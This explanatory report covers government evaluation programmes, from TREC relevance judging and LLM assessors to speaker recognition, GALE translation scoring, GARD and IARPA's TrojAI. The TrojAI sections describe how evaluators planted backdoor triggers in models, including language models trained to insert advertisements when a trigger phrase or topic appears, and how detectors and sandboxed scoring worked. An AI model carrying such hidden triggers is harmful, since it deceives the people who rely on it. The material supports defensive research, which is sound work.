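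Voorhees then built many alternative answer keys for 48 of the topics by picking one of the three assessors for each topic, and ranked all the systems again under each key. She compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. NIST reports a mean of 0.938, so on average about 97 of every 100 pairs stayed in the same order.

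The scores themselves did change with the assessor, so they are useful only for comparison. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warned that directly comparing scores from different years' collections is invalid. A sponsor can therefore learn from TREC which of two methods is better on the same collection, but a rise in the best score from one year to the next does not prove progress, because the topics and documents have also changed.

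Voorhees worked for NIST and was testing NIST's own method, so an outside repetition is valuable. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the 2019 collection, whose 43 topics are short web queries with no narrative. Eight retrieval researchers judged passages on a four-point scale. The overlap was only 0.15. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", for example, one person accepted any passage that put the airport near Paris, and another wanted travel details. The rankings of systems were still similar, with a mean tau of about 0.90, which means the order of about 5 in 100 pairs of systems was reversed.

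### Documents that nobody judged

The disagreement studies did not settle whether pooling is unfair to a system that did not contribute to the pool. Justin Zobel, a retrieval researcher, devised a test for this in 1998. For each set of results, he removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only that set had contributed, then scored the set again. In the example above, only system C contributed document 95, so removing it from the key would lower C's score from 0.75 to 0.39.

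The effect was far smaller with real pools. In the main collection of the fifth TREC, a system's unique documents raised its score by 0.5 per cent on average and 3.5 per cent at most. The average for the third TREC was 2.2 per cent. Zobel found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that had a lot of them, but the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems. Researchers took this as evidence that they could safely use the collections to test systems built later. Collections for searching across languages did worse on a stricter version of the test, which removes everything that only one group contributed. The average change was 6.3 per cent in one year and 8.0 per cent in another.

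Zobel's test cannot detect a bias that all the contributing systems share. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found such a bias in a collection that NIST built in 2005 from about a million newswire stories. Fifty sets of results had contributed their top 55 documents for each of 50 topics. One set came from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research, whose system did not rely on the words of the topic. It took the 250 most common terms from documents that assessors had marked relevant to the same topic in an older collection, adjusted their weights, and searched for them.

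Sabir's score of 0.266 was only slightly above the median, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pools were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. Without them, its score would have been 0.202. Buckley and three NIST co-authors therefore checked how often the relevant documents contained the words in the topic's title. The average was 0.719 in the new collection and 0.588 in the older one, and the new collection's figure was higher for 48 of the 50 topics. Sabir's unique documents averaged 0.530.

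They attributed the difference to crowding. Most systems rank first the documents that contain the title words. As a collection grows, these documents become more numerous, until they fill the pool and push out relevant documents that use other words. The collections also differed in their assessors and types of document, but these differences seemed unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Crowding was probably worse in the collections of 25 million web pages that NIST had built for another part of TREC, where a given title word appeared in almost nine out of ten of the documents judged relevant. Yet one of these collections had done reasonably well on Zobel's test, with an average change of 3.9 per cent. Nearly all the groups had searched with the title words, partly because the rules required at least one such run, so their systems missed the same kinds of relevant documents as the answer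 key. Buckley and colleagues considered these collections fair for comparing title-word methods, but not for testing a different kind of system.

They found no cheap remedy. One alternative is for the assessor to keep reading results from whichever system has just supplied a relevant document. In a simulation, this recovered 79 per cent of the relevant documents while the assessor read 48 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The savings would let NIST pool about twice as deeply for the same money, but that is still not enough for the largest collections. NIST now discourages researchers from using its 2021 web search collection because of the same kind of bias.

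Heavy reuse can also wear out a collection, as Parry and colleagues found with the 2019 collection. They scored their new annotators against the official judgements as if the annotators were search systems. They used nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results and gives more credit for highly relevant documents near the top. The annotators scored about 0.81 at best, and the leading systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scores well above the human figure has probably learned the original assessors' opinions rather than how to search better. Nobody had published such a score, but some of the strongest systems lost ground when Parry and colleagues scored them with the new judgements.

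### Tracks, and the one that joined speech to text

Since 1994 TREC has divided its work into tracks, each with its own task and usually its own participants. Volunteer researchers from outside NIST coordinate many of the tracks. In a track's first year, the organisers often have to define the problem before they can measure it well. Past subjects have included spam, legal records, genomics, blogs and clinical trials.

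Spoken document retrieval began in 1997 and brought together the two NIST groups that had been running the speech and text tests. It grew out of a meeting at the 1996 conference, where Spärck Jones and others discussed searching the output of speech recognisers. DARPA's speech community had a collection of recorded news broadcasts that might be large enough to test this, according to *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track* by Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees.

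In the first test, each system had to find one particular story among 1,451 for each of 47 topics. NIST's text specialists wrote half the topics to be hard for search engines, and its speech specialists wrote the other half to test recognition. The groups searched three versions of the stories: human transcripts, transcripts from IBM's recogniser with a word error rate of 50 per cent, and, if they had a recogniser, their own transcripts. This separated recognition errors from search errors. The best system, from the University of Massachusetts, ranked the right story first for 37 topics using the human transcripts, 36 using a recogniser from Dragon Systems and 30 using IBM's.

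The organisers had expected poor results and prepared measures that gave partial credit, which they hardly needed. But the collection of 1,451 stories was at least a hundred times smaller than the usual text collections, so the test could not show that the technology would work in practice.

The 1998 track tested retrieval from 87 hours of broadcasts, using pooling and average precision. NIST wanted a baseline transcript that all the groups could search, but the Carnegie Mellon recogniser it had chosen would have needed nearly two years to process the recordings on one workstation, so NIST built a cluster of 40 inexpensive computers. Four groups also ran their search engines on transcripts from several other groups' recognisers. Retrieval got worse gradually as word errors increased, with an average correlation of 0.87. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the speech specialists counted only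 errors in the names of people, places and organisations. Errors in names therefore affected search more than errors in other words, a difference that the overall word error rate does not show.

By 1999 the collection had grown to 557 hours and 21,754 stories. Garofolo and colleagues, who had run the track, called it a success because it had shown that existing technology could search realistic recordings.

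### What TREC runs now

In 2025, 73 groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks. Most of the tracks now involve large language models. The most popular was on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection and writes an answer that cites what it found. Other tracks covered conversational search, questions about short videos, shopping, and films or books that the user only half remembers. For a track on choosing the best language model for a question, NIST's assessors rewrote each question until none of three current models could answer it satisfactorily.

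Written answers are harder to score than ranked lists. The assessor drafts a list of "nuggets", which are facts that a good answer must contain or questions that it must address. For each sentence in a system's answer, the assessor checks whether the cited document is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and then whether the sentence covers a nugget. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that assessors check only whether the citation supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true, and that the same sentences in random order would get the same score.

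The loss of reusability may matter more. Once an assessor has marked a document as relevant, that judgment applies to every later system that finds it, but a new system that writes its own answer produces text that nobody has judged. TREC's lasting product had been collections that researchers could reuse without paying for more assessment, and its most popular task no longer produces them.

NIST planned seven tracks for 2026 and merged two related evaluations, one of video and one of language processing, back into TREC. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires every proposal to include a plan for writing topics and judging results without NIST's resources, because NIST cannot predict so far ahead what will be available.

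### Language models as assessors

Language models can judge documents far more cheaply than people can, and several studies have found that they do it well. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises two of the main ones. Thomas and colleagues found that a model's labels were comparable with those of TREC's assessors and substantially better than crowd workers' labels. Upadhyay and colleagues compared human, automatic and mixed judging on a large scale and found that automatic judgements ranked systems in much the same order as human ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that other comparisons give tau values of 0.8 and higher.

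A tau of 0.8 means that about one in ten pairs of systems switches order, compared with three in a hundred when Voorhees replaced one human assessor with another. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but it suggests that a model at the bottom of that range is not a full substitute for a second person.

Models also tend to overrate relevance, as *NormasTCU* (2026) found in a study of a specialised Portuguese-language collection. Their judgements were good enough to compare systems by nDCG@10 or by the rank of the first relevant document, but not by the number of relevant documents in the top ten. *NormasTCU* still recommends them as a possible stable baseline where the budget allows only one human annotator. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes a compromise where people judge 256 documents, and a small classifier for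 each topic learns from their judgements and labels the rest. In its tests, the classifiers tended to reproduce the human rankings of systems better than a prompted language model did when many documents were left unjudged.

The most serious objection is that language models may favour search systems that also use language models, which Clarke and Dietz reported, according to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026). Disagreement among human assessors does little harm to a ranking because one assessor's quirks are unlikely to help the same system on every topic. A model used as the assessor would apply the same quirks to every topic, and many of the systems it judged might share them. Checking the model against past human rankings would not reveal this bias if the past systems worked differently, just as Zobel's test did not reveal the bias towards title words.

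NIST has not accepted automatic judging for general use. The call for 2027 describes it as "research topics rather than accepted practice" and warns track organisers that correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough to validate it. In 2026 NIST set up a common task evaluation of automatic judging, the AutoJudge track. Participants' models were due to label new results from other tracks in mid-September, about two weeks before the human judgements were expected. The organisers planned to rank the models by how well they agreed with the human judges, and to analyse where the models failed.

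## In which other programmes did NIST keep the score, and in which did someone else?

NIST's role in evaluation varied by programme. It ran the speaker recognition tests from design to publication. In a DARPA translation programme, it implemented a measure that DARPA had chosen. Other organisations did most of the evaluation in two DARPA AI programmes, one on explaining AI decisions and the other on resisting hostile input. The table compares six cases. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, collects recordings and texts for research.

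| Programme | Sponsor | Defined the task | Made the test data | Scored | Made public | Who could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition, from 1996 | NIST and outside sponsors | NIST, after consulting participants and sponsors | Mostly LDC | NIST | Best results, without team names | Anyone |
| OpenMT translation tests, 2001–15 | DARPA at first; NIST led from 2006 | NIST, with IBM's metric | LDC | NIST | Each team's score | Anyone |
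| GALE translation, from 2005 | DARPA | DARPA | LDC | LDC's editors and NIST | Some scores | Three funded teams |
| Babel keyword search, from 2011 | IARPA | IARPA and NIST | Contractors and two university centres | NIST | Data and some results | Funded teams; anyone for the "surprise language" |
| Explainable AI, 2017–21 | DARPA | DARPA and the Naval Research Laboratory | Teams at first; common problems planned | Naval Research Laboratory | A retrospective | Funded teams |
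| GARD, on hostile input | DARPA | DARPA and its researchers | MITRE | Armory test software | Tools and a dataset | Funded teams; tools open to all |

### Speaker recognition

A speaker recognition system compares a recording of a known person with a second recording and decides whether the same person is talking in both. NIST has tested such systems since 1996, mainly on telephone conversations. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, by Przybocki, Martin and Le, explains how NIST scored them.

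A speaker recognition system can miss, by rejecting a recording of the right person, or raise a false alarm, by accepting an impostor. It scores each comparison and accepts those above a threshold, so a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The best balance depends on the use. In *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, Gonzalez-Rodriguez contrasts a low-stakes service that wants to avoid annoying real customers with a high-security one, where accepting an impostor is far worse.

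NIST fixed the balance by giving a miss a cost of 10 and a false alarm a cost of 1, and by assuming that the right person is speaking in 1 per cent of cases:

cost = (10 × 0.01 × miss rate + 1 × 0.99 × false alarm rate) / 0.1

A system that always answered "no" would miss every time and never raise a false alarm. Its numerator would be 0.1, so dividing by 0.1 gives it a cost of 1. A system that misses 10 per cent of the time and raises false alarms 1 per cent of the time has a cost of about 0.2. If the two rates are swapped, the cost is 1.0, which is no better than always answering "no". Teams had to choose their thresholds before they saw the answers. A system that separated voices well could still score badly with a poor threshold, and Gonzalez-Rodriguez thought this choice was perhaps the most critical part of an entry.

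In 1996 NIST introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which plots the miss rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Its axes are stretched so that the curves of good systems do not crowd into one corner. The curve can show the team's chosen threshold, the threshold that would have given the lowest detection cost, and the equal error rate, where the two rates are the same.

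The best system's equal error rate fell by about half between 2004 and 2005, and at a miss rate of 10 per cent its false alarm rate fell by a factor of about fifteen. A couple of teams ran their 2004 systems on the 2005 recordings to check whether the new recordings were easier. The results suggested that they were slightly easier, but that this explained only a small part of the improvement.

Any organisation could enter the speaker tests. In 2006, 39 organisations or groups of organisations registered, and a telephone-speech challenge in 2019 drew 1,347 submissions from 67 organisations, according to NIST. Unlike TREC, the tests shielded teams that scored poorly. Teams could present their own scores but agreed not to compare them directly with their rivals', and Przybocki and his co-authors published the best curves without naming the teams. They said this let teams try risky methods without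 fear of public embarrassment.

Gonzalez-Rodriguez, whose laboratory in Madrid took part in the tests, wrote that NIST designed each new round by balancing the participants' suggestions against its sponsors' priorities. Other researchers can use the data after a round ends, though sometimes only after a long delay. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* (2026) contains about 10,321 hours of speech with the answer keys, and its catalogue entry dates from July 2026.

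### OpenMT

NIST's open tests of machine translation began in 2001 as part of TIDES, a DARPA language programme. From 2006 NIST led them itself, and any researcher who accepted the rules could enter, according to NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010). The last regular round was in 2012, and a final challenge followed in 2015. For the 2012 round, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) collected the texts and human translations, and NIST wrote the scoring software, according to the LDC's *NIST 2012 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation* (2013).

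The main metric was BLEU, which IBM had developed. It scores a system's output from 0 to 1 by counting how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in one or more human translations of the same text. A computer can calculate it in moments, so researchers could also use it in their daily work.

In 2005 each system translated 100 news articles from Arabic, Chinese or both. NIST (2005) published each team's scores by name. Google came first in the main Arabic test with 0.5131, ahead of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute with 0.4657. Google also led in Chinese, with 0.3531 against the institute's 0.3073. IBM, which had designed the metric, came third in Arabic and sixth in Chinese, so it had no obvious advantage. The teams ran their own systems and sent in only the translations. NIST warned that the results were not a product test and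 did not indicate how well the systems would work in real applications.

BLEU scores also depend heavily on the reference translations. In its 2006 evaluation, NIST saved money by reusing test data from DARPA's GALE programme, and added a set of its own. The GALE documents had one human translation each and NIST's had four. IBM's score on Arabic news text was 0.4542 on NIST's set and 0.2432 on the GALE set, according to NIST (2006). The documents also differed, but a system has more chances to match a phrase with four translations than with one, so NIST reported the two sets separately.

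### GALE

DARPA launched GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) in 2005 to translate Arabic and Chinese speech and text and to find information in the results. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI and BBN, and could drop the weakest each year.

The programme manager, Joseph Olive, did not want to use BLEU. Olive (2006), in *Language Research at DARPA*, called it a great tool for research but objected that it was not sensitive to whether a translation was accurate or comprehensible, and that it favoured statistical systems. A translation that shared many phrases with a good one could badly mislead a soldier or analyst. In one of Olive's examples, a system translated "the city of Baquba" as "the city of penalty".

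DARPA chose a measure based on human editing, the human-targeted translation error rate (HTER). An editor makes the fewest changes needed to give the system's English the same meaning as a human translation. The editor does not need to know Arabic or Chinese.

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the reference translation

A shift moves a run of words and counts as one edit, however long the run is. DARPA's accuracy figure was 100 per cent minus the HTER. Olive's example needed 11 edits for 33 words, which made it 67 per cent accurate.

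NIST had to make this work. It had kept the translations that teams submitted to its open tests, so it could try the new measure on them before GALE's first evaluation. Przybocki, Sanders and Le warned in *Edit Distance* (2006) that the new tests would be "neither automatic nor completely repeatable", because they depended on the editors' decisions. In their first trial, five volunteers edited the output of three Arabic systems. The best system's error rate ranged from 25.1 to 27.9 per cent depending on the editor, and the worst system's from 41.4 to 50.7 per cent, so the editors agreed less when the translation was poor.

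A second trial, on Chinese, compared the measures with careful human judgements of whether each translation conveyed the meaning. The average correlation with those judgements was 0.831 for human editing and 0.764 for BLEU, though the trial covered only two systems and a few editors.

Human editing also took far more work. *Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes GALE's second round. LDC recruited and trained 36 editors, and four of them worked on each translation, two making the first edits and two checking them. NIST designed the editing software and divided the material into batches that mixed the teams, languages and types of text, so that no team's work went mainly to lenient or strict editors. The editors reviewed 1.56 million words, which would take some 3,900 hours at LDC's estimate of about three hours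 for 1,200 words.

In the first year DARPA required 75 per cent accuracy for text and 65 per cent for speech. The Associated Press reporter Bergstein (2006), in *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*, gave BBN's results:

| Material | Target | BBN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 75% | 75.3% |
| Chinese text | 75% | 75.2% |
| Arabic speech | 65% | 69.4% |
| Chinese speech | 65% | 67.1% |

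BBN passed both text targets by less than half a point. In NIST's trial, the choice of editor alone had moved the best system's score by almost three points. Using several editors reduces that variation, but a margin of 0.2 or 0.3 points is still too small to show reliably that a system passed. The teams also had the test material in their own offices and took the test on their honour. DARPA's director and Olive kept all three teams and made the rules stricter.

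By 2008, 90 per cent of the translated material had to reach the target, according to Language Log's *HTER* (2008), so a team could no longer offset bad translations with very good ones. The Chinese results were disappointing, even though the Chinese targets were lower than the Arabic ones. One GALE team found in experiments that human translators were also less accurate when translating Chinese than Arabic.

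DARPA considered GALE a success. Boland reports in *Fighting Words*, citing the DARPA manager then in charge of the programme, that translation error for unstructured Arabic audio had fallen from 35 to 10 per cent by the programme's end. NIST implemented the measure and calculated the scores, but DARPA chose the measure, set the targets and decided what the scores meant for the teams.

### Babel and the surprise language

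IARPA's Babel programme divided the work more finely, as Rubino describes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*. Workers in the countries concerned recorded and transcribed telephone conversations, and the University of Maryland centre checked the recordings and transcripts. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory prepared them for testing and built baseline systems, which IARPA used to set realistic targets. NIST developed the metric and ran the evaluations, and IARPA used the scores to decide each team's future.

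The systems had to find a given word or phrase in hours of recorded speech. The metric was the actual term-weighted value (ATWV):

ATWV = 1 − average over all keywords of (miss rate + β × false alarm rate)

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that returns nothing scores 0. IARPA chose the weight β, which sets how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. Averaging over keywords gives a rare word the same importance as a common one, which suits an analyst looking for a rare name. If a system finds 90 of the 100 occurrences of one word and misses the only occurrence of another, it has found 90 of 101 occurrences, but its average miss rate is 55 per cent.

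Babel's most distinctive feature was the surprise language. The teams developed their methods on several known languages, and NIST tested them on one it had not announced. IARPA wanted languages that nobody on the teams spoke and barred the teams from hiring language experts, so the test measured how well their methods carried over to a new language. The first surprise language was Vietnamese, in 2013. NIST opened this test to any researcher, while only the funded teams worked on the development languages. Participants had four weeks to build a system and one week to return results after receiving the keywords (Fiscus and Chen, 2013, *Overview of the NIST Open Keyword Search 2013 Evaluation Workshop*). Tamil followed in 2014 and Swahili in 2015, according to NIST's *Open Keyword Search Evaluation* (2013).

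By 2016 the main test gave participants one week to build a system. NIST let them download the locked data two days early and then sent everyone the password at the same time, so that nobody gained from a faster connection.

Some of the progress came from handling the scores better. The highest-scoring entry in the 2013 test used a variant of two techniques, rescaling the scores for each keyword and merging the detections of several systems. Together or separately, they sometimes added 8 to 10 points on a scale where a perfect system gets 100. Rescaling makes better use of a recogniser's output under the metric's rules, but it doesn't improve the recognition itself.

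Rubino, who worked for IARPA, concluded that Babel had proved teams could build an effective keyword search in a week. IARPA and the teams also looked for the causes of the large differences between languages. A system's letter error rate strongly predicted its search score, but a team can measure that rate only after it has built a recogniser.

### Faces and manipulated images

NIST also evaluated image and video systems for defence and intelligence sponsors. For MediFor, DARPA's programme on detecting manipulated photographs and video, it ran challenges that outside groups could enter. It also tested systems for Janus, IARPA's programme on recognising faces in photographs and video taken in uncontrolled conditions. In the 1990s, the Army Research Laboratory ran the tests for FERET, the Defense Department's face recognition programme. NIST later took over face recognition testing from the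 laboratory and became the main government tester of commercial systems.

### Explainable AI

The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator for DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems that could explain their decisions, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

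The evaluation plan had two phases. For the first 18 months, the teams would demonstrate their technology on test problems of their own choosing, so results would not be comparable between teams. For the next 30 months, the original plan was for every team to work on one of two common problems that the government evaluator would define. Gunning (2016), the programme's first manager, had told prospective applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the two problem areas were data analysis and autonomy.

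Explanations are harder to score than transcripts because DARPA wanted them to change what users understand or do. An explanation has no single correct version for an evaluator to set aside in advance. Someone has to test it on people, and the result depends on who they are and how hard the task is. Trust is an especially awkward measure, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could increase it. In the speech programmes, the sponsor and the teams had tried to settle the measure first, but for explanations DARPA was paying for research on what makes a good one while the other teams were already building systems to produce them.

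The retrospective aims to describe what succeeded, what failed and what DARPA learned. Its authors include two from DARPA and one from the Naval Research Laboratory, so it is the sponsor's and evaluator's account of their own programme.

### GARD

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought defences against adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately manipulates a model or its input. For example, an attacker may alter an image slightly so that a model misidentifies it, or add corrupted examples to the training data.

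DARPA treated measurement as part of the research, asking for evaluation frameworks alongside theory and defensive algorithms in its solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. On the programme's web page, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, DARPA criticised existing tests for relying on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". GARD would instead test defences in scenarios.

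The test platform was Armory, which ran defences against a range of attacks under repeatable conditions. It drew many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that existed before GARD, and used data from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (DARPA, 2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* traces the library to IBM and adds that Google Research contributed self-study material. Two Six Technologies hosted Armory's code.

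DARPA describes all of these organisations as GARD researchers, so the people who built the test were part of the programme. The evaluation was less independent than in Babel, where NIST scored the systems and had no stake in the methods. GARD did let outsiders use its tools, as DARPA released the platform, the library and a benchmark dataset to the wider research community. However, a public dataset lacks the protection of sequestered data. Maintenance was also a difficulty. According to the notice on Two Six Labs' *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed*, the original version is now deprecated and reserved for GARD performers.

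### When a sponsor chose NIST

The reasons for choosing NIST mostly have to be inferred. In its language programmes, people could largely agree in advance on what counted as a correct answer. A recording either contains a given speaker or does not, and bilingual people can produce a reference translation. The Explainable AI programme had no such reference, and GARD was still looking for a suitable measure, so an evaluator with an established method would have had less to offer them.

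GALE shows that NIST could evaluate a programme without a fully objective answer key. It accepted a measure that relied on human judgement, and spent months finding out how much the judges disagreed. Its advantage there was probably what it had kept from earlier work, including old translations on which it could test the new measure. NIST described OpenMT as a test bed for evaluation techniques that it might then use in sponsored programmes.

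Familiarity may also have mattered, since NIST's speech group had worked with DARPA's language researchers for decades. But DARPA also used NIST outside language and images. NIST's *Past Projects* lists NIST as a member of the government test team for D3M, a DARPA programme on automating the construction of machine learning models. Sponsors did not always choose another evaluator for AI security programmes either, as IARPA chose NIST for TrojAI. The evaluator could know the correct answer for every model in that programme because the test team decided which models would contain a trojan.

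## How was the TrojAI evaluation built?

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, published the formal solicitation that May and started the programme in 2020. According to Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI* (2018), which covered an early version of the solicitation, IARPA initially wanted software that could inspect a neural network trained to sort small images and predict whether it contained a trojan. IARPA planned one year of work with an option for a second. In 2022 it extended the programme to many more kinds of AI and added the goal of mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful.

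*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, is the fullest account of the tests. Kristopher Reese managed the programme for IARPA, and his co-authors include members of the test teams and the performers, so the participants are describing their own work.

### A buyer with a finished model

TrojAI assumed that an organisation receives a trained model from an outside source, such as a vendor or a public website, and must judge whether to trust it. The organisation can run the model and read its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but usually cannot see the training data. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An adversary could train it to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The model would pass an ordinary accuracy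 test unless the test photographs included the patch.

Because of this assumption, the teams did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data, which the buyer would not have. TrojAI's trojans were in the weights rather than the architecture, since a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published design.

The buyer can then test the model for a trojan and reject it if the test is positive, but the test may miss a trojan, and throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Alternatively, the buyer can assume the model is compromised and try to clean it. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no trojan.

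### How the evaluator made its own answer key

TREC's assessors had to read documents to build their answer key, but TrojAI's test team planted the trojans itself.

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first round. The team pasted pictures of invented traffic signs onto road scenes and trained each model to sort the signs into five classes. For half of the models, it also added a coloured polygon to the signs in some of the training pictures and labelled those pictures as the wrong class. These models learned to classify signs normally unless the polygon was present, when they gave the wrong answer. In many models, the polygon triggered the wrong answer on only one class of sign. To keep these models from reacting to the polygon on every sign, the team also put it on signs of other classes and labelled them correctly.

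The trojans became more varied in later rounds. Some triggers worked only in one colour or one position, and others changed the tint of the whole picture. One patch made an object detector overlook a single zebra in a herd. In a simple game, a software agent normally avoided lava but walked into it when the lava squares formed a cross. The team also trained language models to answer a question correctly and then, if the prompt contained the trigger phrase, add an advertisement for a fictional product.

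Because of a software bug, some models that the evaluator labelled as trojaned in the first round had no trigger in them. NIST's page for the round lists four such models in the training set and two among the 100 hidden test models, although NIST had earlier told participants there were four in all. The bug did not affect the holdout set.

The label "clean" was also less certain than "trojaned". A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look tampered with, and so can a normal model under the kind of adversarial attack that GARD studied. The team therefore tried to make all its models accurate and resistant to such attacks, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, and some clean models had trojan-like weaknesses that nobody had planted.

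Planting a trojan could leave clues that a real attacker might have avoided. In an early language model round, the trigger for one model was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model had seen these words together so often in training that it completed the phrase when given only "mercury", so a detector could find the trigger by looking for phrases that the model was unusually likely to complete. In response, the team designed the advertisement trojans, which change the meaning of the model's response instead of making it repeat a fixed text.

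How the team trained the models also affected which detection methods would do well. Some detectors look for unusual patterns in the weights. This is easier when the evaluator made the models by fine-tuning (training further) a public model, because the detector can compare each one with the original. Other detectors search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and these did better than the weight-based detectors on models trained from scratch. The team trained from scratch when it could, to get more varied weights, but could not afford to for large language models.

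### Four test teams

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described the TrojAI evaluation as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). By 2024 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the Energy Department, had joined, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). IARPA gave NIST, APL, SEI and Sandia the same general duties of building datasets and analysing the performers' systems.

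NIST ran the test system and the public leaderboard, and led the work on the reference models. APL's work included reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The cross of lava squares drew on an idea that APL's Chace Ashcraft and a colleague had published, which was to use triggers that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings. SEI studied how to plant a trojan by editing a model's weights directly, which needs far less data than training does. SEI's Keltin Grimes and colleagues showed that the trigger can be a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase. Sandia's share is harder to separate from the others', though seven of its staff co-wrote the final report.

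The performers in the later years were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, Peraton Labs and SRI International, each working with university partners or other subcontractors. NIST also invited anyone else to submit detectors. It adjusted the difficulty after each round and passed the results to IARPA.

### The reference models

The programme's datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. Adding up the counts that Reese and colleagues give for each round produces these totals:

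| Kind of model | Example of a task | Dates | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Naming a traffic sign | 2020–24 | 6 | 6,790 |
| Language processing | Judging whether a review is positive | 2021–23 | 6 | 6,882 |
| Object detection | Finding each object in a picture | 2022–23 | 2 | 918 |
| Cybersecurity | Recognising malware | 2022–24 | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | Crossing a grid without touching lava | 2023–24 | 4 | 1,912 |
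| Large language models | Following instructions | 2024 | 3 | 194 |
| **Total** | | | **27** | **19,264** |

The smallest models were malware classifiers with only a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The 194 large language models make up 1 per cent of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage.

The team trained many more models than it used, leaving 28,235 that were either spares or not good enough. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalogue entry for these models, warns that they "should not be considered high quality". To be used, a model had to do its normal job well, since ordinary errors could be mistaken for a trojan. In the first round, it had to classify more than 99 per cent of images correctly. A trojaned model also had to respond reliably to its trigger, because it is doubtful whether a model should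 be labelled "trojaned" if its trojan hardly ever works. For the first round on large language models, a trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The team trained 209 models for that round and used only a small fraction of them.

The team also designed each dataset as an experiment. In the first round, it varied three factors to learn which made a trojan hard to detect: the type of network, the size of the trigger (about 6 or 20 per cent of the sign's area) and the share of poisoned pictures in the target class (about 10 or 50 per cent). None had a clear effect on the detectors' scores.

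NIST divided most datasets into three parts. It published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could build their detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets hidden. It scored submissions on the test set. Initially, it used the holdout set at the end of a round to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Later it left old rounds open to new submissions and used the holdout set when the test team thought it useful. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models.

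The training sets shrank over time. The first four image rounds released about 1,000 models each, and one language round in early 2021 released 1,656, but no later round released more than 384. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two training models, both trojaned, for the first round on large language models, although the final report's table gives 12. The reduction was deliberate. A buyer who has to check one model is unlikely to have a thousand similar ones already known to be clean or trojaned, so a detector that needs them would be of little use. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme wanted to find out whether detectors could adapt to a new kind of model from one or two examples.

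### One submission, from upload to score

A team submitted its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST used the Singularity format because its containers run without administrator rights on the host computer. The team uploaded the container to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account. NIST's security policy allowed no incoming connections to the test system, so the system checked the account for new files every 10 to 15 minutes.

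A team could start with the smoke test server, which ran its container on a few public models for up to 30 minutes to find crashes and formatting errors before the official run. According to NIST's *System Architecture*, the evaluation server had the same hardware and software but used the hidden models and allowed up to 36 hours.

For an official run, the system copied the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The virtual machine had no network connection, so the detector could not look anything up or send anything out. The system then called the detector once for each hidden model, and each time the detector had to write its estimated probability that the model contained a trojan. If it crashed or ran out of time, the system recorded 0.5 for the missing answers. NIST also suppressed log messages because a detector could have used them to carry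 hidden data back to its developers, according to NIST's *Submission*.

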